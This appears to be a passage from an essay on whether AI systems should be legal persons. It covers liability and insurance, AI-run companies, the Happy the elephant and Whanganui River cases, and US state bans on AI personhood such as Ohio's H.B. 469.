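Their best example is the International Tin Council, an organization of states that tried to control the world market in tin. When the price collapsed, the council could not pay its debts, and the English courts refused to let its creditors recover the money from the member states. Courts sometimes disregard an artificial person and hold the people behind it liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they do so rarely and unpredictably. If an AI acts without any human in charge, there may be no one behind it to hold liable.

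The law could require the AI to have capital or insurance, but a capital requirement works only if it is close to the worst likely damage, which few owners could afford. Suppose a machine earns its owner €50,000 a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing €10 million of damage. The expected damage is €100,000 a year, so an owner who could pay for it, and had to, would not run the machine. If the machine is a separate person with €1 million in capital, the owner risks only €10,000 a year on average and comes out €40,000 ahead. The capital could also be gone before a victim makes a claim.

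Compulsory insurance for the full €10 million is better. An insurer that understood the risk would charge at least €100,000 a year, and the owner would leave the machine switched off. Insurance therefore answers much of the objection, except where the policy excludes deliberate wrongs or one defect causes losses across thousands of copies. But as in Marta's case, the same policy would work without making the machine a person. Novelli and colleagues write that most jurists prefer to adapt existing liability rules in this way, but that doing so may not be enough as AI systems become more autonomous.

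Personhood would add more where the law cannot reach an owner, which is closer to the case Salib and Goldstein have in mind. The AI they describe pursues its own goals, and owning property would give it something to lose. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant mainly worry about a machine that makes money for a human and absorbs the human's liabilities. A statute could address both concerns by giving an AI limited rights while keeping any owner or operator fully liable.

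### Companies that AI runs

Fines can deter a company because humans make its decisions. Managers fear losing their jobs, and shareholders fear losing money. The 2018 open letter rejected the company model for robots because a robot has no human behind it. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary on US legislation, accepts that sanctions deter companies through the humans behind them. But like Kurki, it argues that sanctions could deter an AI with goals of its own, in this case by taking away its money or computing power. The commentary acknowledges that the overall effect on AI behaviour is unclear.

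The contrast between companies and AI is weaker when an AI runs the company. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human but does not require a limited liability company to have a human manager. An AI could therefore gain many of a person's practical powers through a scheme like Shawn Bayern's, without any legislature deciding that it should. Liebman cites a 2024 article in which Linda Halsey argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI. AI Frontiers points out that the state bans do not address whether a non-person can run a corporation, and suggests that AI-run companies might provide evidence about how AI responds to legal incentives.

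They would also be a risky experiment. Lawmakers gave companies limited liability on the assumption that their managers would have something to lose. An AI-run company could keep limited liability without such managers, which is presumably why Argentina's bill requires a human promoter with unlimited liability. Even AI Frontiers, which opposes the bans, thinks today's large language models probably should not be legal persons. It favours small trials of narrow legal statuses and would consider specific prohibitions, for example on AI voting.

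### Happy the elephant

The case for making animals legal persons rests on the animals' own interests. Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. In 2018, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, petitioned for a writ of habeas corpus on her behalf. This writ requires a jailer to justify holding someone. The group wanted Happy moved to a sanctuary and relied on evidence that elephants are intelligent and self-aware. In an experiment published in 2006, Happy had recognized herself in a mirror.

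New York's highest court rejected the petition by five votes to two in June 2022. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, however intelligent elephants may be. She reasoned that animals, unlike the human species, cannot take on legal duties.

The majority also feared that if an elephant could challenge her confinement, people who kept pets, farm animals or service animals might have to defend keeping them. The majority thought any such change was a matter for the legislature. Liebman rejects this deference, arguing that personhood is a common-law question that courts have a responsibility to answer.

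Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, pointed out that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, and to help wives and children, when the law gave them few rights. He thought the court should ask whether Happy's confinement was cruel enough to justify a remedy, not whether she fitted an existing definition of a person. Judge Jenny Rivera, also dissenting, argued that Happy's autonomy gave her a claim to liberty. She added that the ability to bear duties could not be the test, because humans who cannot bear them can still use the writ.

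An AI agent that can keep to a contract is a better candidate for legal duties than an elephant, so the majority's point about duties might not exclude it. The majority's points about humanity and social disruption still would. The dissents depend on what confinement does to Happy, so they would support an AI's claim only if the way it is treated can be good or bad for it.

The comparison with animals depends on sentience. Elephants have brains and share evolutionary origins with us, so their signs of distress are good evidence that they suffer. A language model has learned from text in which humans describe their suffering, so it could produce similar descriptions without feeling anything.

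Salib and Goldstein would base AI rights on behavior rather than consciousness. They note that scientists disagree about what produces consciousness, and that humans have a poor record of granting rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, as factory farming shows. They expect that an AI free to make its own bargains could look after its own welfare. That approach would not help an AI that, like Happy the elephant, could suffer but had nothing to sell and threatened nobody.

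### The Whanganui River

New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in March 2017, although rivers can neither feel nor act. The Māori of the river, who regard it as an ancestor, had contested the Crown's control of it since the nineteenth century. The act that settled their claim recognizes the river, from the mountains to the sea, as a living whole called Te Awa Tupua. It gives Te Awa Tupua the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. It also gives it the parts of the riverbed that the Crown had owned, so the settlement did not have to choose between the Crown and the tribes as their owner.

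Two people act for the river through an office called Te Pou Tupua. The Crown nominates one, and the tribes with interests in the river nominate the other. They must act in the river's interests and uphold values that the act sets out.

Liability can be harder to arrange. In the same month, an Indian court declared the Ganges and the Yamuna to be legal persons and made state officials their guardians. The state government went to the Supreme Court, asking among other things who would have to compensate the victims of a flood. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

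The Whanganui act shows that a legislature can create a legal person without finding that it is sentient or able to act, as long as somebody can act for it. But the river has its status because of what it means to particular people, and they help choose its representatives. No community has a comparable claim to speak for an AI system. The system's developer knows it best, but would have a conflict of interest in any dispute with it.

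A court could appoint somebody independent to represent an AI. Solum mentions a 1925 case in which an Indian family disputed custody of its idol and the idol got its own counsel. He suggests that a guardian could represent an AI trustee in a lawsuit. Ecuador's constitution instead allows anyone to sue on behalf of nature, and in 2011 private citizens used this right to stop a road-widening project that was damaging a river. If anyone could sue for an AI, rival groups might go to court with different ideas of what was good for it.

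What a guardian should argue on an AI's behalf depends on why the AI has legal status. The guardian of an AI trustee could follow the terms of the trust. If the law protected an AI for its own sake, the guardian would have to work out what the AI's interests were. Unlike a river or an elephant, the AI could say what it wanted, but the company that developed it could have trained it to want whatever suited the company. If the AI asked to stay under the company's control, the guardian would have to decide whether to believe it.

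## What do US state laws and bills against AI personhood do?

Some state lawmakers responded to campaigns for legal personhood for elephants and rivers by trying to prevent it in their own states. They wrote nonpersonhood laws, which deny legal personhood to listed non-human entities. The earliest were mainly about animals and nature, but also covered AI. Since 2025, more of the bills have focused on AI, and some also specify who is liable for the harm it causes.

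### Idaho and Utah

In February 2022, Tammy Nichols, a Republican in Idaho's House of Representatives, introduced a bill denying personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". Read literally, the bill denied personhood to humans, who are animals, and perhaps to companies. Within a week she introduced House Bill 720, which changed "animals" to "nonhuman animals" and protected corporations and other entities that Idaho already recognized. The House passed it 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5, and the governor signed it on 31 March.

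According to Liebman's account of the legislative hearings, Nichols told colleagues that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for non-humans and called her bill "proactive". The agriculture industry had raised the issue with her because it feared its business would suffer if farm animals became persons. When asked for examples of harm elsewhere, she described an orangutan that had been a legal person in another country and came to Florida under an agreement that it would keep that status.

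The orangutan was Sandra, who had lived in Argentina since 1994. An animal rights group went to court for her in 2014, and an administrative court held that she was a non-human person, but an appeal court vacated that part of the decision. Sandra did move to a sanctuary in Florida, but Liebman found no agreement about her status and no obvious way to make an enforceable one. Nichols also claimed that a planned robot brothel in Texas had been about to give its robots workers' rights. A Canadian company did plan one in Houston in 2018, but the city banned it, and Liebman found no sign that anyone had mentioned rights for the robots.

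Utah followed in 2024 with House Bill 249, sponsored by the Republican Walt Brooks. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024) prohibits any "governmental entity" from granting or recognizing legal personhood in any of 11 categories, including AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The term covers courts, local councils and the legislature itself. Brooks said that a constituent had suggested the idea, and he accused environmentalists of using personhood as a weapon. Opponents wanted to keep personhood possible for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The bill passed the House 58 to 11 and the Senate 19 to 6, with no floor debate in the Senate.

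The ban does little to constrain the legislature, because a later legislature can repeal it, but it binds judges and local councils, who cannot. As AI Frontiers points out, AI systems had no rights for these laws to take away, so the main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood in future cases.

### Two bans or four?

Liebman counts two enacted bans on AI personhood, in Idaho and Utah, while AI Frontiers counts four, adding North Dakota and Tennessee. The total depends on whether a statutory definition counts as a ban.

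North Dakota's 2023 bill would originally have denied personhood to AI, animals and corporations. Lawmakers removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. Liebman leaves out the enacted law because it does not forbid anyone to grant personhood.

Tennessee's 2026 law, Senate Bill 837, is also a definition. As filed, it defined "life" and "natural person" as well as "person". According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate replaced that text with one sentence that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the Tennessee Code. The House passed the bill 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, and it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists it among six AI measures that Governor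 Bill Lee signed.

Under Tennessee's enacted text, a judge would read "any person" in an older statute as excluding AI. Lawmakers can still give AI systems rights by naming them in a new statute. The text also does less than its sponsors' publicity suggested. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cited AI chief executives and AI candidates for office, but the text affects these only where another provision requires the chief executive or candidate to be a "person".

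### Ohio's House Bill 469

Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced a much more detailed bill, *H. B. No. 469*, in the Ohio General Assembly in September 2025. The table separates the clauses that could change who pays for harm from those that only settle what an AI is or may do.

| Section | Provision | Could it change who pays? |
|---|---|---|
| 1357.01 | Defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produces outputs by computation | Only by setting the reach of the other clauses |
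| 1357.02 | Declares AI nonsentient for all purposes of state law; denies it personhood and consciousness | No |
| 1357.03 | Voids any marriage between an AI and a human or another AI | No |
| 1357.04 | Voids any appointment of an AI as a company's officer, director or manager | No |
| 1357.05 | Bars AI from owning property; assigns its assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it | Indirectly, by deciding who owns the assets |
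| 1357.06 | Makes the owner or user responsible for harm; makes developers and manufacturers liable for defects | Yes |
| 1357.07 | Requires owners to supervise AI that could affect safety, welfare or property | Yes, since failure may be negligence |
| 1357.08 | Voids any attempt to hold an AI itself liable | No, because an AI cannot be liable now |
| 1357.09–10 | Requires safety measures; a label such as "aligned" does not by itself excuse anyone | Possibly, as evidence of carelessness |
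| 1357.11 | Sets conditions for reaching a parent company | Yes |
| 1357.12 | Requires owners or developers to report serious incidents | No |

Ohio's H.B. 469 defines AI very broadly. Cory Scott, a cybersecurity specialist at Cleveland State University, told lawmakers that the definition covers spellcheckers and GPS navigation, according to Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. This breadth hardly affects the marriage clause but matters a great deal for liability. Another sign of hasty drafting is that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term, as Strohacker (2025) notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the legislature's official summary.

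Suppose this bill were in force and the delivery robot in the earlier example had injured Marta in Ohio, causing $80,000 in losses. The company operating the robot counts as its owner. Section 1357.06 makes owners or users responsible for any harm and does not mention fault, so the company would apparently have to pay even if it had been careful. But section 1357.07 adds that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which would hardly be necessary if owners always had to pay. A court would have to choose between these readings, and if it decided that the bill requires negligence, Marta might have to prove that the company was careless.

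The bill is also unclear about whether developers are liable for misuse. Claggett told Evans that companies would not be blamed when somebody misused well-made software, and the bill says developers are not liable for misuse alone. But it defines "owner" to include anyone who creates an AI system, so a developer could also be an owner, and the bill holds owners responsible for harm from misuse. A court could resolve this conflict by applying that rule only to owners who "directed or employed" the AI, which may be what Claggett intended.

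If the operator were a subsidiary with almost no money, Marta could pursue its parent company if she showed that someone had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages, that someone had used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent had directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies. This directly addresses the problem of the empty shell, which can arise without AI personhood, since the shell here is an ordinary company.

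None of the clauses about status would help Marta. Of these, section 1357.04 has the clearest practical effect. It would block Shawn Bayern's route to an AI-run company by voiding the AI's appointment as manager. The property clause would leave some disputes unresolved, because the bill does not specify who gets the assets when different companies develop, deploy and operate the same system.

The House Technology and Innovation Committee heard Claggett on 21 October 2025, two supporters on 4 November, and three more witnesses on 13 November, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, was the only opponent to testify. It argued that product liability law already covers defective design. Scott, who broadly approved of the bill, replied that this law generally does not cover software, because software is not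 tangible property. If he is right, the clause on defects would change the law significantly. He asked for an exemption for open-source developers, who could find the liability prohibitive.

Claggett promised amendments, including a tighter definition of AI. By June 2026, the House had listed no further hearings, and the bill appears to still be in committee. It will lapse if it does not pass before the 2025–2026 session ends.

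### The spread to other states

Lawmakers in 12 states had introduced bills of this kind by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers. Many of the bills copied each other. Tony Rost, who runs an organization called The Harder Problem, points out in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri used Utah's definitions and its 11 categories. Washington's bill was a reaction to Everett voters' decision three months earlier to give the Snohomish River legal rights. None of the three states had enacted a ban by September.

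Missouri also had bills modelled on Ohio's. A Senate committee heard one of them in March 2026 (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959, which did not become law, would have declared AI not conscious and barred it from marrying or holding any legal rights or responsibilities.

Oklahoma came closer to enacting a law when its House passed Cody Maynard's House Bill 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill resembled Idaho's and had sponsors from both parties, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Kentucky may be next. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, announced a bill to prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered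 a 'person'* (James, 2026). Her involvement suggests the issue is becoming less partisan than it was in Idaho and Utah, where the votes split largely along party lines.

### What the sponsors want

Claggett's main argument is about accountability. He wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Ohio committee that a company could otherwise deploy an AI agent, let it cause harm and then deny responsibility.

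Banning AI personhood does little to address the reasonable worry that companies will use AI systems to escape liability. No American court treats an AI as a person, so a company cannot transfer its liability to one. A company that wants to escape blame is more likely to argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the harm, which it can do whatever the AI's legal status. Ohio's rules on owners and parent companies address that argument, but Tennessee's one-sentence law does not.

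Sponsors also believe that humans are unique. Claggett bases his bill on *imago dei*, the doctrine that God made humans in his own image, and says that a donkey that could speak would still not be human. Mark Pody, who sponsored Tennessee's bill in the Senate, wanted a line between machines and "God-created life". On this view, better technology could never justify AI personhood, so there is no reason to wait for more evidence. The argument will not persuade people who do not share the belief. It also does not explain why all these states let companies be persons, since companies are not made in God's image either. Claggett could answer that companies act through humans, but that argument would rest on accountability rather than theology.

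A more recent concern is that people are becoming attached to chatbots. Maynard said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that stories of people trying to marry AI companions showed how confused the public had become, according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. Michele Reneau, who sponsored the Tennessee bill in the House, mentioned suicides among people who had formed intense attachments to chatbots. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on these bills, argues that denying AI personhood is unlikely to change how a child experiences a chatbot. That seems right, and rules on how companies design chatbots and whom they let use them would address the concern more directly. Supporters argue more convincingly that the marriage clause would keep an AI from making medical or financial decisions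 as somebody's spouse.

### Do the laws fit any theory of personhood?

Liebman argues that the Idaho and Utah statutes fit neither of the main theories of legal personhood. Both states have laws against animal cruelty, so on the orthodox view animals there are already legal persons in a minimal sense, but the statutes deny that they are persons.

The statutes also fit the bundle theory poorly, because they treat personhood as something a government grants or withholds all at once. Liebman considers three ways to read the ban. If it means that animals and AI may hold no incidents of personhood at all, it conflicts with existing law, since a pet in Utah can be the beneficiary of a trust. If it means only that they may not hold every incident at once, it prohibits very little, because even young children, who are legal persons, lack some. If it means that they may not hold enough incidents to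 count as a person, nobody knows how much is enough, and a judge could not tell whether a sentient robot might have a right to a power supply but not to property.

The statutes fit a simpler idea, that a person is a human being. Liebman replies that this identifies who is a person without explaining why, and companies are an obvious exception. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article, identifies another possible inconsistency. Idaho and Utah also treat embryos as people. If they do so because of what an embryo may become, the same reasoning might apply to AI. But lawmakers who think an embryo is already human do not need to rely on its potential.

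The inconsistency alone does not make the statutes bad law, because a legislature is free to ignore theories. Vagueness is a more practical problem, and it was part of a lawsuit against Utah. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which had brought Happy the elephant's case, and Salt Lake City lawyer Joel Ban sued in January 2025. Their *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* argued that the statute violated the state constitution by telling courts what to conclude in common-law cases. It added that the wording cast doubt on the personhood of corporations, which Utah's statute, unlike Idaho's, does not expressly protect.

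In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof*, the Utah Attorney General's Office replied that the statute only codified an old principle, under which humans and entities that the law explicitly recognizes can be persons. That reading would protect corporations. The state also argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury of their own, and that someone in a real dispute over a pet trust would be better placed to sue. On 8 May 2025, the trial court dismissed the case on justiciability grounds, meaning that it was not a dispute the court could properly decide. The dismissal leaves the constitutional question open for a plaintiff with more at stake. Rost's June 2026 article calls the case pending, but that is probably out of date, since Liebman records the dismissal and mentions no appeal.

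### Can a legislature decide whether AI is conscious?

A legislature can tell courts to treat every AI system as non-sentient whatever the evidence, though no statute can change whether a system is conscious. The law often uses fixed rules like this. In Utah, for example, a child under five cannot be liable for negligence, so judges don't have to assess how sensible a particular four-year-old is.

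Such rules work best when the general answer is reliable. Rost contrasts the AI bills with legal definitions of death and intoxication, which rest on broad scientific agreement. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. These researchers mostly build AI rather than study consciousness, but their estimate is still high enough to make a permanent rule look unwise.

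Ohio's declaration would probably not affect any case today, because AI systems have no legal protection that depends on sentience. But if a city later banned cruelty to conscious machines, or someone asked a judge to appoint a guardian for an AI, the declaration could settle the matter before anyone heard evidence. It would not bind the federal government or other states, and Ohio's lawmakers could repeal it.

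The bill's liability rules don't require AI to be nonsentient either. Ohio could make the owner of a sentient robot pay for harm it caused, just as the law can make an animal's keeper pay. Scott's testimony shows how easily responsibility and sentience can be confused. He wanted the bill to refer to consciousness instead of sentience, because animals are sentient but nobody considers them rational decision-makers. That reasoning makes sense for deciding who can be responsible for a decision, but it is irrelevant to whether a machine can suffer.

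Rost proposes keeping the bans but making them temporary. Oklahoma's bill, for example, could have been written to expire after ten years unless lawmakers renewed it. Alternatively, a review could become compulsory if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Any of these states can repeal its statute by an ordinary vote, so Rost exaggerates when he says that the current laws settle the question permanently. But somebody would have to campaign for repeal, and AIs can't vote and have few allies. An expiry date would make lawmakers reconsider the ban even if nobody campaigned against it, and those who want the ban now would lose little.

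AI Frontiers proposes replacing the broad bans with narrow ones. A state worried about marriage could refuse to allow or recognize marriages between humans and AI systems. It could also bar AI from voting, or from using bank accounts and the stock market. The financial ban would be a substantial restriction and would rule out the purchasing agent with its own fund, but lawmakers could debate it as a question about money without deciding what a person is or whether a machine can feel.
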